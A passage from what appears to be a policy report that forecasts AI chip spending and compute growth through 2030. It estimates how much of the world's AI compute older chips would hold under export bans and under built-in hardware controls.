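Higher costs don't bring the limit much closer, because budgets have risen too. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, so one company could pay for a $250 billion system in 2028, especially if it spread the cost over two years. A $1.4 trillion system in 2030 would take about 60% of what analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend in 2029 and 2030 combined. Nesov's conclusion that the trend can continue until 2028 but not until 2030 still seems right.

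The 1.4x figure describes the size of each new system, so its worldwide equivalent is growth in the compute added each year. If total installed compute had been growing 2.5x a year when spending stopped rising, it would still grow about 1.8x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third (own calculation, assuming price-performance improves 30% a year).

A fall in Nvidia's profit margin could also soften a slowdown. In the discussion under Nesov's post, estimates of that margin ranged from about 25% to 60% of the cost of a data center. If weak demand or competition eliminated it, the same budget would buy 1.3 to 2.5 times as much compute. This one-time gain would equal one to three and a half years of ordinary improvement in price-performance.

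Nesov's revised estimate of about 1.55x a year, which allows for investment growing 1.1x a year, is an average over decades. Nesov expected a painful bust in the early 2030s, then faster growth from a lower level. The largest projects of the dot-com boom around 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and many of the companies behind such projects did not last. Yearly chip shipments could fall until AI companies recovered from a similar bust, even if growth averaged 1.55x over the long run.

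### Longer lead times

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that spending growth could slow before the money runs out. Investors don't know what returns AI will bring, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide on the next one. Each step takes longer than the last because larger projects need things that take longer to build.

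| What limits the project | A lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
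| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that until around 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so lead times themselves would lengthen by less than two years. The forecast is five years later because the delays accumulate over successive rounds of investment, so it depends heavily on investors waiting for results before each new round.

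Even with the delay, computing power would grow about 2x a year, compared with 2.9x without it (own calculation). This assumes that spending grows about 1.5x a year on average, reaching $1 trillion in 2035, and that price-performance improves 30% a year.

Edelman and Ho doubted the size of the effect. They thought lead times might lengthen by only four months per tenfold increase, not eight, although elsewhere they put that figure at about a year. Investors might learn to predict returns without waiting for a product. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, though a project of that size normally takes about two years. A government program or more automated construction could shorten lead times further.

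So far, AI companies have not slowed down in the way the model predicts. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

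Investors have committed money before seeing returns. Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and much of the financing was in place before its revenue rose sharply.

The prediction in the last row of the table has been more accurate. A chip factory serves many customers, so the relevant figure is the whole industry's spending, which passed $300 billion in 2025. The model would predict a chip shortage at that level, and one occurred in 2026. The evidence for long lead times is therefore strongest for factories. The boom has provided evidence against the idea that cautious investors would slow each round, though investors may become more cautious after losses.

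### How much compute is left for the leading labs

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow their compute faster than the world's total grows by taking a larger share of that total. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. With xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the share was still less than half. The rest runs smaller companies' models, recommendation systems and other kinds of AI.

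If two labs hold 20% of world compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's total. They reach this limit sooner if other leading labs are growing just as fast.

To keep up 4x growth, capital spending would then have to more than double every year. Epoch AI expects total AI capital spending to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which is almost 1% of world output and 3% of US output. If price-performance improved by 30% a year, spending would have to roughly triple each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029 (own calculation). Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

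If the argument is right, compute will grow more slowly for the leading labs, but it may not for the world as a whole. Labs that can no longer take compute from other users have to pay for new chips, and their bids could raise total spending for a while. Before that point, existing compute would also move between companies. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1, equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2.

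### Spending plans

Companies were still increasing their budgets in late 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the full year total $720 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027.

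Some of this spending would be hard to cancel. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. The commitments cover several years and include energy as well as equipment.

Analysts expect spending to level off after 2027. The table converts Vanguard's figures for the analyst consensus to compute, using the formula above (own calculation).

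| Year | Hyperscaler capital spending | Growth in spending | Implied growth in new compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $777 billion | 1.9x | 2.4x |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 1.4x | 1.8x |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.1x | 1.4x |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 0.9x | 1.2x |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.1x | 1.4x |

Other forecasts are similar. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a consensus of $5.3 trillion by 2030, close to the sum of the column above. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), which also counts SpaceX, assumes that spending growth will moderate from 2028. In a forecast in Business Journal Daily, worldwide data center spending rises from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.7 trillion in 2030, which would mean that new compute grows about 1.5x a year.

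Analysts have underestimated spending in this boom, though. Tiger Brokers' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* found that analysts had raised their spending forecasts for fiscal 2027 by an average of 183%, compared with a usual revision of 33%. According to The Next Web (2026), the consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

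Analysts may forecast flat spending for years that companies haven't yet discussed simply because they are reluctant to guess. If spending in 2028 turned out 50% higher than the consensus forecast, new compute would grow about 2.0x a year from 2026 to 2028 instead of 1.6x.

### Cash flow and borrowing

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centers out of the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet would reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027.

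Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because it paid a European fine and bought parts for chip systems it plans to sell. Over 12 months, the combined free cash flow of the four largest spenders fell 70% to $62 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. S&P Global Ratings expects all six companies it follows to have negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

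These companies are still profitable, and they can borrow. The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* reported that US hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025. FactSet (2026) reported that they are also turning to new shares and large leases. Fortune (2026) reported in June that JPMorgan expects AI capital spending of $5.5 trillion through 2030 and AI-related debt financing of $4.1 trillion. If the two figures cover the same projects, debt would fund about three-quarters of the spending.

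Epoch AI's study of Anthropic shows how a young company can borrow on this scale. A separate company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion, up to a limit. Google supports the data center loans in a similar way. Investors charged 5.75% interest on most of the debt Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the debt it doesn't.

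Interest rates matter less than they might seem to. Raising the rate on a five-year loan with equal yearly payments from 5.75% to 8.5% increases each payment by about 8% (own calculation). Rental prices for chips have moved by more than that within a few months. The danger is that lenders might stop lending, and Broadcom's and Google's guarantees could make this more likely in a slump. If AI companies stopped paying their leases, Broadcom would have to cover losses just as orders for its chips were falling.

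Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading labs' compute, and spending since then supports this. But the lending terms date from before November's share sell-off, so they don't show what lenders would accept after a longer fall in share prices.

### Revenue and share prices

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by February and was about $50 billion at the end of November. But according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), it had not grown in two months and was about 20% below OpenAI's plan. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round.

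Weak sales at one company don't show that demand for AI is weak. Some early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and Google has been gaining market share. OpenAI's revenue had also grown 50% between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). With a reported $130 billion on its balance sheet, OpenAI could keep losing cash at this year's rate for almost three years, but it would have to rent less new compute than planned if investors stopped adding to that money.

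AI shares fell sharply in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, linked the first drop to midterm voters' support for limits on data centers. On November 5, an index of chip companies fell as much as 11.2%, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Later in the month, the Nasdaq lost 10% in a week. On December 4, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia's shares fell another 8% and CoreWeave's 12%.

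Investors had several worries, including higher interest rates, local opposition and a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) argued that they were judging how companies pay for AI more than the technology itself. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double a year earlier, and in early December Anthropic's shares were still 45% above their November offer price.

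The sell-off is therefore better evidence of tighter funding for weaker borrowers, such as CoreWeave, than of falling demand for compute. The largest companies are under less financial pressure. CFO Dive cites S&P Global's view that the boom hasn't yet taken on the financial risks that made the dot-com boom fragile, though the companies' cash cushion is shrinking. S&P Global thinks investment cycles turn when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Treasury yields near 5% bring that point closer by raising financing costs.

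### The case that the boom continues

Revenue could grow fast enough to support higher spending. LPL Financial (2026) estimated that a typical hyperscaler's cloud business would earn a mid-teens percentage return on its investment if revenue grew more than 30% a year from 2025 to 2030. Amazon says its cloud business can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If other hyperscalers' cloud businesses grow as fast, the spending already planned for those years would pay off.

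Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone hope to repeat the Anthropic deal by financing more than 20 gigawatts of chips for AI labs through 2028. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, that would cost nearly $700 billion (own calculation).

How far revenue can rise depends on what AI can do. Nesov reasoned from today's technology giants that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world earns a company about $100 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic each already earn about half that. If AI can do a large part of people's jobs, the better comparison is with the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year.

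Suppose wages are $50 trillion and AI companies earn a tenth of that. Their $5 trillion of revenue could support several times today's capital spending, but not the $10.6 trillion that 2.5x growth would require in 2030. Great commercial success would probably delay the slowdown by a year or two, but not prevent it. Some economic models justify much more spending. One, GATE, implies that investing $25 trillion in AI right away would be worthwhile, though Edelman and Ho consider this result dubious. Even if investors accepted it, they couldn't quickly buy that much compute, because chip factories take years to build.

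The financial evidence points to another large increase in spending in 2027 and slower growth after that. From 2028, new compute would probably grow 1.3x to 1.5x a year if the consensus is right, and could grow about 2x a year if analysts are again too cautious. A fall in yearly shipments is less likely, but it would affect old chips' share of total compute the most.

### What a slump does to old chips

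If funding tightens while customers still want compute, owners keep their old chips running because they can't afford replacements and the old chips still bring in rent. Higher interest rates also weaken the case for replacing a chip to free up its power. At five-year contract rents, an 8.5% interest rate would lower a B200's earnings from $2.11 to about $1.90 an hour per kilowatt, further below the H100's $2.33 (own calculation).

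Bankruptcy wouldn't necessarily remove chips from use either. If Anthropic defaulted on its lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the chips sold. A buyer who paid half price could make money at rents that had bankrupted the first owner.

If customers want less compute, some chips sit idle. The next table compares the two kinds of slump with steady growth (own calculation, assuming no permanent retirements). Each case starts with 100 units of compute when a control takes effect, including 60 added in the previous year. In both slumps, companies add only 30 units a year for the next two years. In the second, customers need only 120 units in total, and owners run the newest chips first.

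| Two years after the control | Old compute running | New compute running | Old compute idle | Old share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments keep growing 2.5x a year | 100 | 525 | 0 | 16% |
| Funding tightens, demand holds | 100 | 60 | 0 | 63% |
| Demand falls | 60 | 60 | 40 | 50% |

In both slumps, old chips make up a much larger share than they would if the boom continued, because companies add so few new ones. A fall in demand offsets only part of that increase.

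Few owners would switch off rented chips to save on running costs. If rents fell by about three-quarters, as the H100's did between its peak and December 2025, an A100 would rent for about 36 cents an hour, barely above the 30 cents assumed earlier for running it, while an H100 would still rent for about 72 cents. A100s now make up only a small part of the world's compute. In a slump, a bigger problem for owners is chips that no one will rent at any price, and the oldest would probably be among the first to sit idle.

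Idle chips no longer count toward the installed stock, but their owners might sell them cheaply to buyers who couldn't afford them during the boom, or switch them back on when demand recovers. The installed stock of pre-control chips during a slump could therefore understate how much compute those chips could supply later.

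## How much compute would pre-control chips hold by 2030?

Suppose a control takes effect at the end of 2026, and let the stock of AI compute on that day be 100 units. If the stock grows 2.5x a year, companies will have added 60 of those units during 2026, and the real figure should be close to that. If Epoch AI's trend continues until then, the stock will total about 53 million H100-equivalents, so one unit is roughly half a million.

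The share those 100 units hold at the end of 2030 depends on how much compute companies add over the preceding four years. The table shows six paths for those additions, leaving out chip retirement for now. The paths draw on forecasters' work but are illustrations, not published predictions, and the shares are this report's own calculations.

| Path | Added in 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Stock at end of 2030 | Pre-control share |
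|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 2.5x | 150 | 375 | 938 | 2,344 | 3,906 | 3% |
| Growth slows gradually | 140 | 240 | 336 | 408 | 1,224 | 8% |
| Spending stays flat | 82 | 113 | 154 | 211 | 660 | 15% |
| Shipments stay flat | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 340 | 29% |
| Shipments halve | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 220 | 45% |
| Shipments halve, then recover | 30 | 30 | 75 | 188 | 423 | 24% |

If shipments stay flat, for example, companies add 4 × 60 = 240 units, the stock reaches 340, and the pre-control share is 100/340, or 29%.

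### What each path assumes

If growth continues at the 2.5x trend for four more years, the world would have about 2 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030.

In the gradual slowdown, the stock grows 2.4x in 2027, 2.0x in 2028, 1.7x in 2029 and 1.5x in 2030. This follows Europe 2031, which argues that a shortage of EUV machines will slow growth a little more each year. If its figures are converted from gigawatts to computing power, pre-control chips would hold 7% to 14% of the stock (own calculation). The share depends on how fast chips become more efficient and whether Europe 2031's 2031 total is for the start or the end of that year.

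In the flat-spending path, which is Nesov's case, companies spend as much each year as they did in 2026, and compute grows only because each dollar buys 1.37 times as much of it as the year before. That rate lies between Epoch AI's estimate of 1.3x and Nesov's of 1.4x. At 1.3x, pre-control chips' share would be 17% instead of 15%. If improvement slowed to 1.15x a year, it would be 22%.

Wall Street analysts also expect spending to level off, but only after one more large increase in 2027, which would lower the pre-control chips' share of compute to about 11% (own calculation). *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) puts the spending they expect at roughly 3% of US economic output every year from 2027 to 2029.

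Flat shipments would be a much worse outcome for the industry than flat spending. If price-performance kept improving 1.37x a year and companies bought a constant 60 units a year, their spending would fall 27% annually. Hyperscaler budgets would drop from $777 billion to about $220 billion in 2030, less than these companies spent in 2024. Shipments could also stay flat if budgets held steady and price-performance stopped improving.

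For shipments to halve in 2027, spending would have to fall by nearly two-thirds in one year. Spending on telecom and fiber networks once fell in a similar way. Slok notes that it peaked at 1.2% of US output in 2000, then collapsed and tipped the economy into a mild recession.

### A slump followed by a recovery

In the recovery path, shipments halve for two years and then grow 2.5x a year again. Pre-control chips make up 63% of the stock at the end of 2028, 43% at the end of 2029, and 24% at the end of 2030. Another year of the same growth would reduce their share to 11%. If the recovery began a year later, in 2030, their share at the end of that year would be 38%.

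Hyperscaler spending has dipped and recovered before. According to Vanguard, it fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, then rose 56% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. With price-performance improving 1.37x a year, those growth rates would multiply shipments by 2.1 in the first year and 2.4 in the second, so a 2.5x rebound is somewhat optimistic.

The amount of AI compute sold roughly quadrupled in 2023 despite the dip in total spending, because companies moved money to AI from other equipment. AI now takes up much more of their budgets, so they have less money to shift from other equipment, and another cut in total spending would be more likely to reduce AI chip purchases.

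A slump beginning in 2028 would have a much smaller effect than one beginning in 2027. If companies added 140 units in 2027, as in the gradual slowdown, and then half as much in each of the next three years, pre-control chips would hold 22% of compute at the end of 2030, about half the 45% they would hold if shipments halved immediately.

### Service life

The earlier evidence on service life gives low, middle and high estimates of four, six and nine years. If every chip lasts four years, none of the original 100 units will still be running at the end of 2030. If every chip lasts six years, 84 will be, and if every chip lasts nine years, 99 will be. The chips added after the control will all still be running in each case.

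| Path | Four-year lives | Six-year lives | Nine-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 2.5x | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Growth slows gradually | 0% | 7% | 8% |
| Spending stays flat | 0% | 13% | 15% |
| Shipments stay flat | 0% | 26% | 29% |
| Shipments halve | 0% | 41% | 45% |
| Shipments halve, then recover | 0% | 21% | 23% |

If chips last at least six years, the share of compute held by pre-control chips depends far more on how fast total compute grows than on how long chips stay in service. Moving from the fastest growth to the slowest raises that share by about 40 percentage points, while extending service lives from six years to nine adds at most four.

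If every chip lasted four years, the pre-control share of the stock would fall to zero by the end of 2030, but the decline would be more gradual than the table suggests. At the end of 2029, pre-control chips would still hold 25% of the stock if shipments stayed flat and 40% if shipments halved. Chips also don't all retire at the same age. If half of them lasted three years and half lasted five, the average would still be four, but pre-control chips would hold 12.5% at the end of 2030 with flat shipments and 22% with halved ones (own calculation).

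Service life also depends on why growth slows. A chip shortage slows shipments and encourages owners to keep old chips, so six- or nine-year lives are the best assumptions in that case. If shipments halve because customers want less compute, many old chips may sit idle or retire early, and old chips would make up less than 41% of running compute.

### If the control comes later

The later a control starts, the more chips it leaves uncovered and the less time new chips have to outnumber them. The next table shows the share of compute that pre-control chips would hold at the end of 2030 for three starting dates, assuming chips last six years (own calculation).

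| Path | Control at end of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 2.5x | 2% | 6% | 16% |
| Growth slows gradually | 7% | 19% | 38% |
| Spending stays flat | 13% | 26% | 43% |
| Shipments stay flat | 26% | 44% | 63% |
| Shipments halve | 41% | 56% | 71% |
| Shipments halve, then recover | 21% | 28% | 35% |

In the gradual slowdown, delaying the control by two years raises pre-control chips' share of compute in 2030 from 7% to 38%. That is almost as high as the share would be if the control started on time but shipments immediately halved. For a fixed target date such as 2030, the control's start date can therefore matter as much as the industry's growth.

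Part of the increase comes from having less time between the control and 2030. If the stock of compute kept growing 2.5x a year, pre-control chips would hold 2% of it four years after the control, regardless of when the control started. The rest of the increase comes from the slowdown beginning before the control.

With flat shipments, for example, a control at the end of 2027 would start with a stock of 160 units, only 60 of them less than a year old. Four years later, at the end of 2031, pre-control chips would make up 33% of the stock, which is the ceiling if chips last six years. With a control at the end of 2026, their share after four years would be 26%.

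The worst time for a control to take effect would be just as a boom ended. If companies added 140 units in 2027 and 70 in each later year, a control at the end of 2027 would leave 52% of the 2030 stock uncovered, compared with 19% for a control a year earlier.

### The record of past forecasts

People have been forecasting a slowdown in AI chip sales for several years. In August 2024, the research firm Omdia estimated that the market for AI data center chips had grown from just under $10 billion in 2022 to $78 billion in 2024. It expected the market to reach $151 billion in 2029, with a turning point in 2026, according to Electronic Products & Technology (2024).

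UKTIN's *Omdia* summarizes the reasoning of Alexander Harrowell, Omdia's principal analyst. He thought that the largest AI models had stopped growing in early 2021 and that newer models of a given size were becoming more efficient. Developers would need less computing power for each model, though cheaper AI would also attract more users.

A year later, Omdia put 2024 sales at $123 billion and expected $207 billion in 2025, well above its earlier forecast for 2029. It again predicted a slowdown, with sales growing about 7% a year to only $286 billion in 2030. Harrowell again cited more efficient models, along with a shift to smaller, specialized ones.

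Sales passed that level within about a year. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. That is a yearly rate of $430 billion from one company. Nvidia's figure includes networking and other equipment, but even if a quarter of the revenue came from things Omdia doesn't count, the yearly rate would be above $320 billion.

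Forecasts of company spending have also been too low. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) found that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected hyperscaler spending to grow about 20% that year, but it grew more than 50% both times. In December 2025, analysts expected hyperscalers to spend $527 billion in 2026, with growth slowing to 25% by the end of the year. But in the third quarter, spending by the four largest companies was growing 84% a year. In an extreme case, analysts' estimate of Alphabet's spending in fiscal 2027 had risen from $82 billion to $301 billion, according to a Barron's analysis republished by Tiger Brokers.

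Dean predicted in April 2025 that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25x a year through 2027, which was bold compared with Omdia's forecast but still too low. TechInsights' *Narrative*, from late 2025, forecast AI processor sales of $220 billion in 2025, more than $500 billion by 2028 and more than $800 billion in 2030. Nvidia's revenue suggests that the market is well ahead of that schedule.

| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
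|---|---|---|
| Omdia, 2024 | $151 billion of AI data center chips in 2029 | Omdia expected $207 billion in 2025 |
| Omdia, 2025 | $286 billion in 2030 | Nvidia's data center revenue alone reached a yearly rate of $430 billion in 2026 |
| Analyst consensus, December 2025 | $527 billion of hyperscaler spending in 2026 | About $777 billion |
| Dean, April 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | About 20 million |
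| Dean, April 2025 | 40 million at the end of 2026 | On course for about 53 million |

Errors like these carry over into estimates of the old share. Someone using Omdia's forecast in 2024, with sales growing 14% a year and price-performance improving 1.37x, would have predicted that at the end of 2026, chips sold by the end of 2024 would make up about 25% of the AI compute sold since 2022. The actual figure is on course to be 13% (own calculation).

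S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) describes a similar forecasting error. After a stronger 2025 than expected, the company raised its forecast of total AI infrastructure revenue through 2030 by 25%. It now expects yearly revenue to rise from $337 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030, average growth of 28% a year. If chip spending grew at that rate from 2027 through 2030, the old share would be about 8%, the same as in the gradual slowdown (own calculation).

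This record is a good reason to doubt forecasts of an early slowdown, but a weaker reason to expect the boom to last until 2030. All of these forecasts were tested during the same boom, so most of their errors come from underestimating demand for AI. Forecasters who underestimated the boom may also fail to foresee its end. At least one group, the AI Futures Project, has cut its estimate for 2030, from 435 gigawatts to 300.

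### How likely is each path?

Growth of about 2.5x looks plausible for 2027. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December that the company expected revenue to grow about 75% in fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). That fiscal year covers nearly all of 2027. With price-performance improving 1.37x, Nvidia's shipments of compute would grow 2.4x. If the whole industry's shipments grew at that rate, they would add 144 units in 2027, close to the 140 in the gradual-slowdown path and the 150 in the continued-growth path.

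A seller's forecast of its own sales calls for some caution, but S&P Global found that leading AI suppliers had consistently beaten their forecasts. Nvidia also raised its outlook at a difficult time. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 36% in a month.

Growth is much less likely to continue at the same rate through 2030, with a chance of probably around 5%. Companies would have to add about 1.2 billion H100-equivalents in 2030 alone. Even if chips do 25% to 40% more computation per watt each year, that would take roughly 400 to 600 gigawatts of new data centers. By Patel's figures, the 700 EUV machines expected by then could make enough chips to fill only about 200 gigawatts of data centers a year, even if they made nothing but AI chips. The hyperscalers would also have to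 spend about $8.6 trillion that year, even with price-performance improving 1.37x a year.

The gradual slowdown is the most likely path, at perhaps 55%. It fits the limits on chip production, the strong orders for 2027 and the market forecasts from S&P Global. The 55% includes the case where spending levels off after 2027, as analysts expect, which would leave pre-control chips with about 11% of compute.

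Flat spending from 2026 onward has perhaps a 20% chance of being the closest match. It fits poorly with Nvidia's outlook for 2027, but spending that rose in 2027 and then fell back could produce a similar total by 2030.

A slump that starts in 2028 or later and sharply cuts shipments is less likely, at perhaps 15%, but the boom is large enough to make one possible. S&P Global found that capital spending relative to depreciation has already exceeded its dot-com peak. Goldman Sachs calculated that hyperscaler spending of $700 billion in 2026 would match the peak of the 1990s telecom boom relative to the economy, and spending has passed that figure.

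That leaves about a 5% chance that shipments stay flat or fall as early as 2027, whether or not they recover later. Companies have already placed many of their orders for that year, and Kress said in December that demand still exceeded supply.

These percentages are rough judgments, not the output of a model. They imply that if the control starts at the end of 2026 and chips last at least six years, pre-control chips will most likely hold 5% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2030. There is about a one in five chance that their share will be substantially larger.

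## How would slower growth affect export bans and built-in chip controls?

An export ban stops a country from getting new chips but doesn't take away the ones it has. The country's computing power can stay about the same for years, but its share of the world's total falls as other countries add chips. If those countries add chips more slowly, its share falls more slowly.

### A country cut off from new chips

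Suppose a country holds 10 of the world's 100 units of AI compute when a complete ban takes effect, and the chips it would have bought go to other countries. If the world's stock grows 2.5x in the next year, to 250 units, the country's share falls to 4%.

The table shows the effect of different growth rates in world shipments after the ban, if shipments grew 2.5x a year before it (own calculation, leaving out retirement). For illustration, the last two columns include output from the country's own factories of 2 units in the first year, growing 1.5x a year after that.

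| Yearly growth in world shipments | No new chips, after two years | No new chips, after four years | Own factories, after two years | Own factories, after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 1.6% | 0.3% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| 1.5x | 3.1% | 1.2% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| 1.25x | 3.7% | 1.9% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| 1x (flat) | 4.5% | 2.9% | 6.8% | 7.7% |

If a country gets no new chips after controls begin, its share of world compute is its starting share multiplied by the fraction of world compute that comes from pre-control chips. If that fraction is 5% to 15% at the end of 2030, a country that started with 10% of world compute would have 0.5% to 1.5%.

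Domestic production matters much more when growth slows in the rest of the world. If world shipments stay flat, the country's share stops falling after about two years and then rises, because its factories make a growing part of the world's new compute. To keep its 10% share, the country has to make 10% of that new compute. In the fourth year, that would be 234 units if shipments kept growing 2.5x a year, but only 6 if they stayed flat.

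The effect on export bans depends partly on what causes the slowdown. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the restrictions on China also cover ASML's EUV machines. A shortage of those machines would slow chipmakers elsewhere but wouldn't directly slow Chinese factories, which already have to do without them.

Smuggled chips have the same effect as domestic production. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, compared with the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China's 10% share. But other smugglers have presumably gone undetected.

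If 1% of the world's new compute leaked to the banned country, smuggled chips would supply about four-fifths of its compute after four years of 2.5x growth, but only a fifth if world shipments were flat (own calculation). A ban's success therefore depends mostly on stopping leaks if growth is fast, but more on how many chips the country had at the start if growth is slow.

A country that expects a ban can stock up beforehand. It also has good reason to run its chips longer, because it can't replace them. Suppose world shipments stay flat and owners elsewhere retire chips after six years. If the banned country ran its chips for nine years, it would still hold about 2.5% of world compute six years after the ban, instead of none (own calculation). The country's companies may also rent chips abroad, which a ban on shipments doesn't prevent.

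### How long built-in controls take to spread

Now suppose that every AI chip shipped after a certain date has a built-in control. By the steady-growth formula, older chips hold 1/G^t of the stock after t years if nobody retires any, where G is the yearly growth factor. Chips with the control reach 90% of the stock when the older chips' share falls to a tenth, which happens once the stock has grown tenfold:

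G^t = 10, so t = ln(10) / ln(G)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln(10) is about 2.3. For growth of 2.5x, ln(G) is about 0.92, so the wait is 2.5 years. The same formula gives the time it takes a country that gets no new chips to fall from 10% of world compute to 1%.

The next table also gives the wait if shipments had grown 2.5x a year until the control began and then slowed (own calculation).

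| Yearly growth | Years to 90%, steady growth, no retirement | Slowdown starts with the control, no retirement | Slowdown starts with the control, six-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5x | 5.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 1.25x | 10.3 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| 1x (flat) | Never | 15 | 5.5 |

Even with flat shipments, the wait can't be longer than the chips' service life, because by then every older chip is out of service. If chips last nine years instead of six, the wait is about 6 years when shipments grow 1.25x a year and about 8 years when they are flat.

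These figures also assume that every new chip has the control. If 5% of new compute came without it, perhaps from factories in a country that refused to take part, coverage would take 3.2 years to reach 90% at steady growth of 2.5x a year and 7.3 years at 1.5x, ignoring the retirement of old chips. If 10% came without it, coverage would never reach 90% (own calculation).

### The CNAS estimate

Built-in controls can start to spread only when chips that have them ship, and engineers first have to develop the controls. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed adding a security module to every high-performance data center chip. The chip would run only if the module confirmed that it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating license.

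Leading chips already have some of the parts needed for built-in controls, but it is hard to protect those parts from an owner who can open the server and tamper with the chip. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop this protection. According to Ansari, they expected widespread deployment to take about another 4 years, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

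Deployment could be "sufficiently widespread", in Ansari's words, at many levels of coverage, each of which implies a different growth rate. If nobody retired any chips, the stock would have to grow about 1.8x a year to reach 90% coverage in four years, 1.5x to reach 80%, and 1.2x to reach half. Four years is therefore a cautious estimate if growth continues at 2.5x a year.

The next table shows the estimate under slower growth, assuming chips last six years (own calculation). The last column describes an industry that has long been growing at the slower rate.

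| Yearly growth in shipments | Coverage after four years if the slowdown starts with the control | Coverage after four years if growth was already slow |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 98% | 98% |
| 1.5x | 90% | 88% |
| 1.25x | 84% | 80% |
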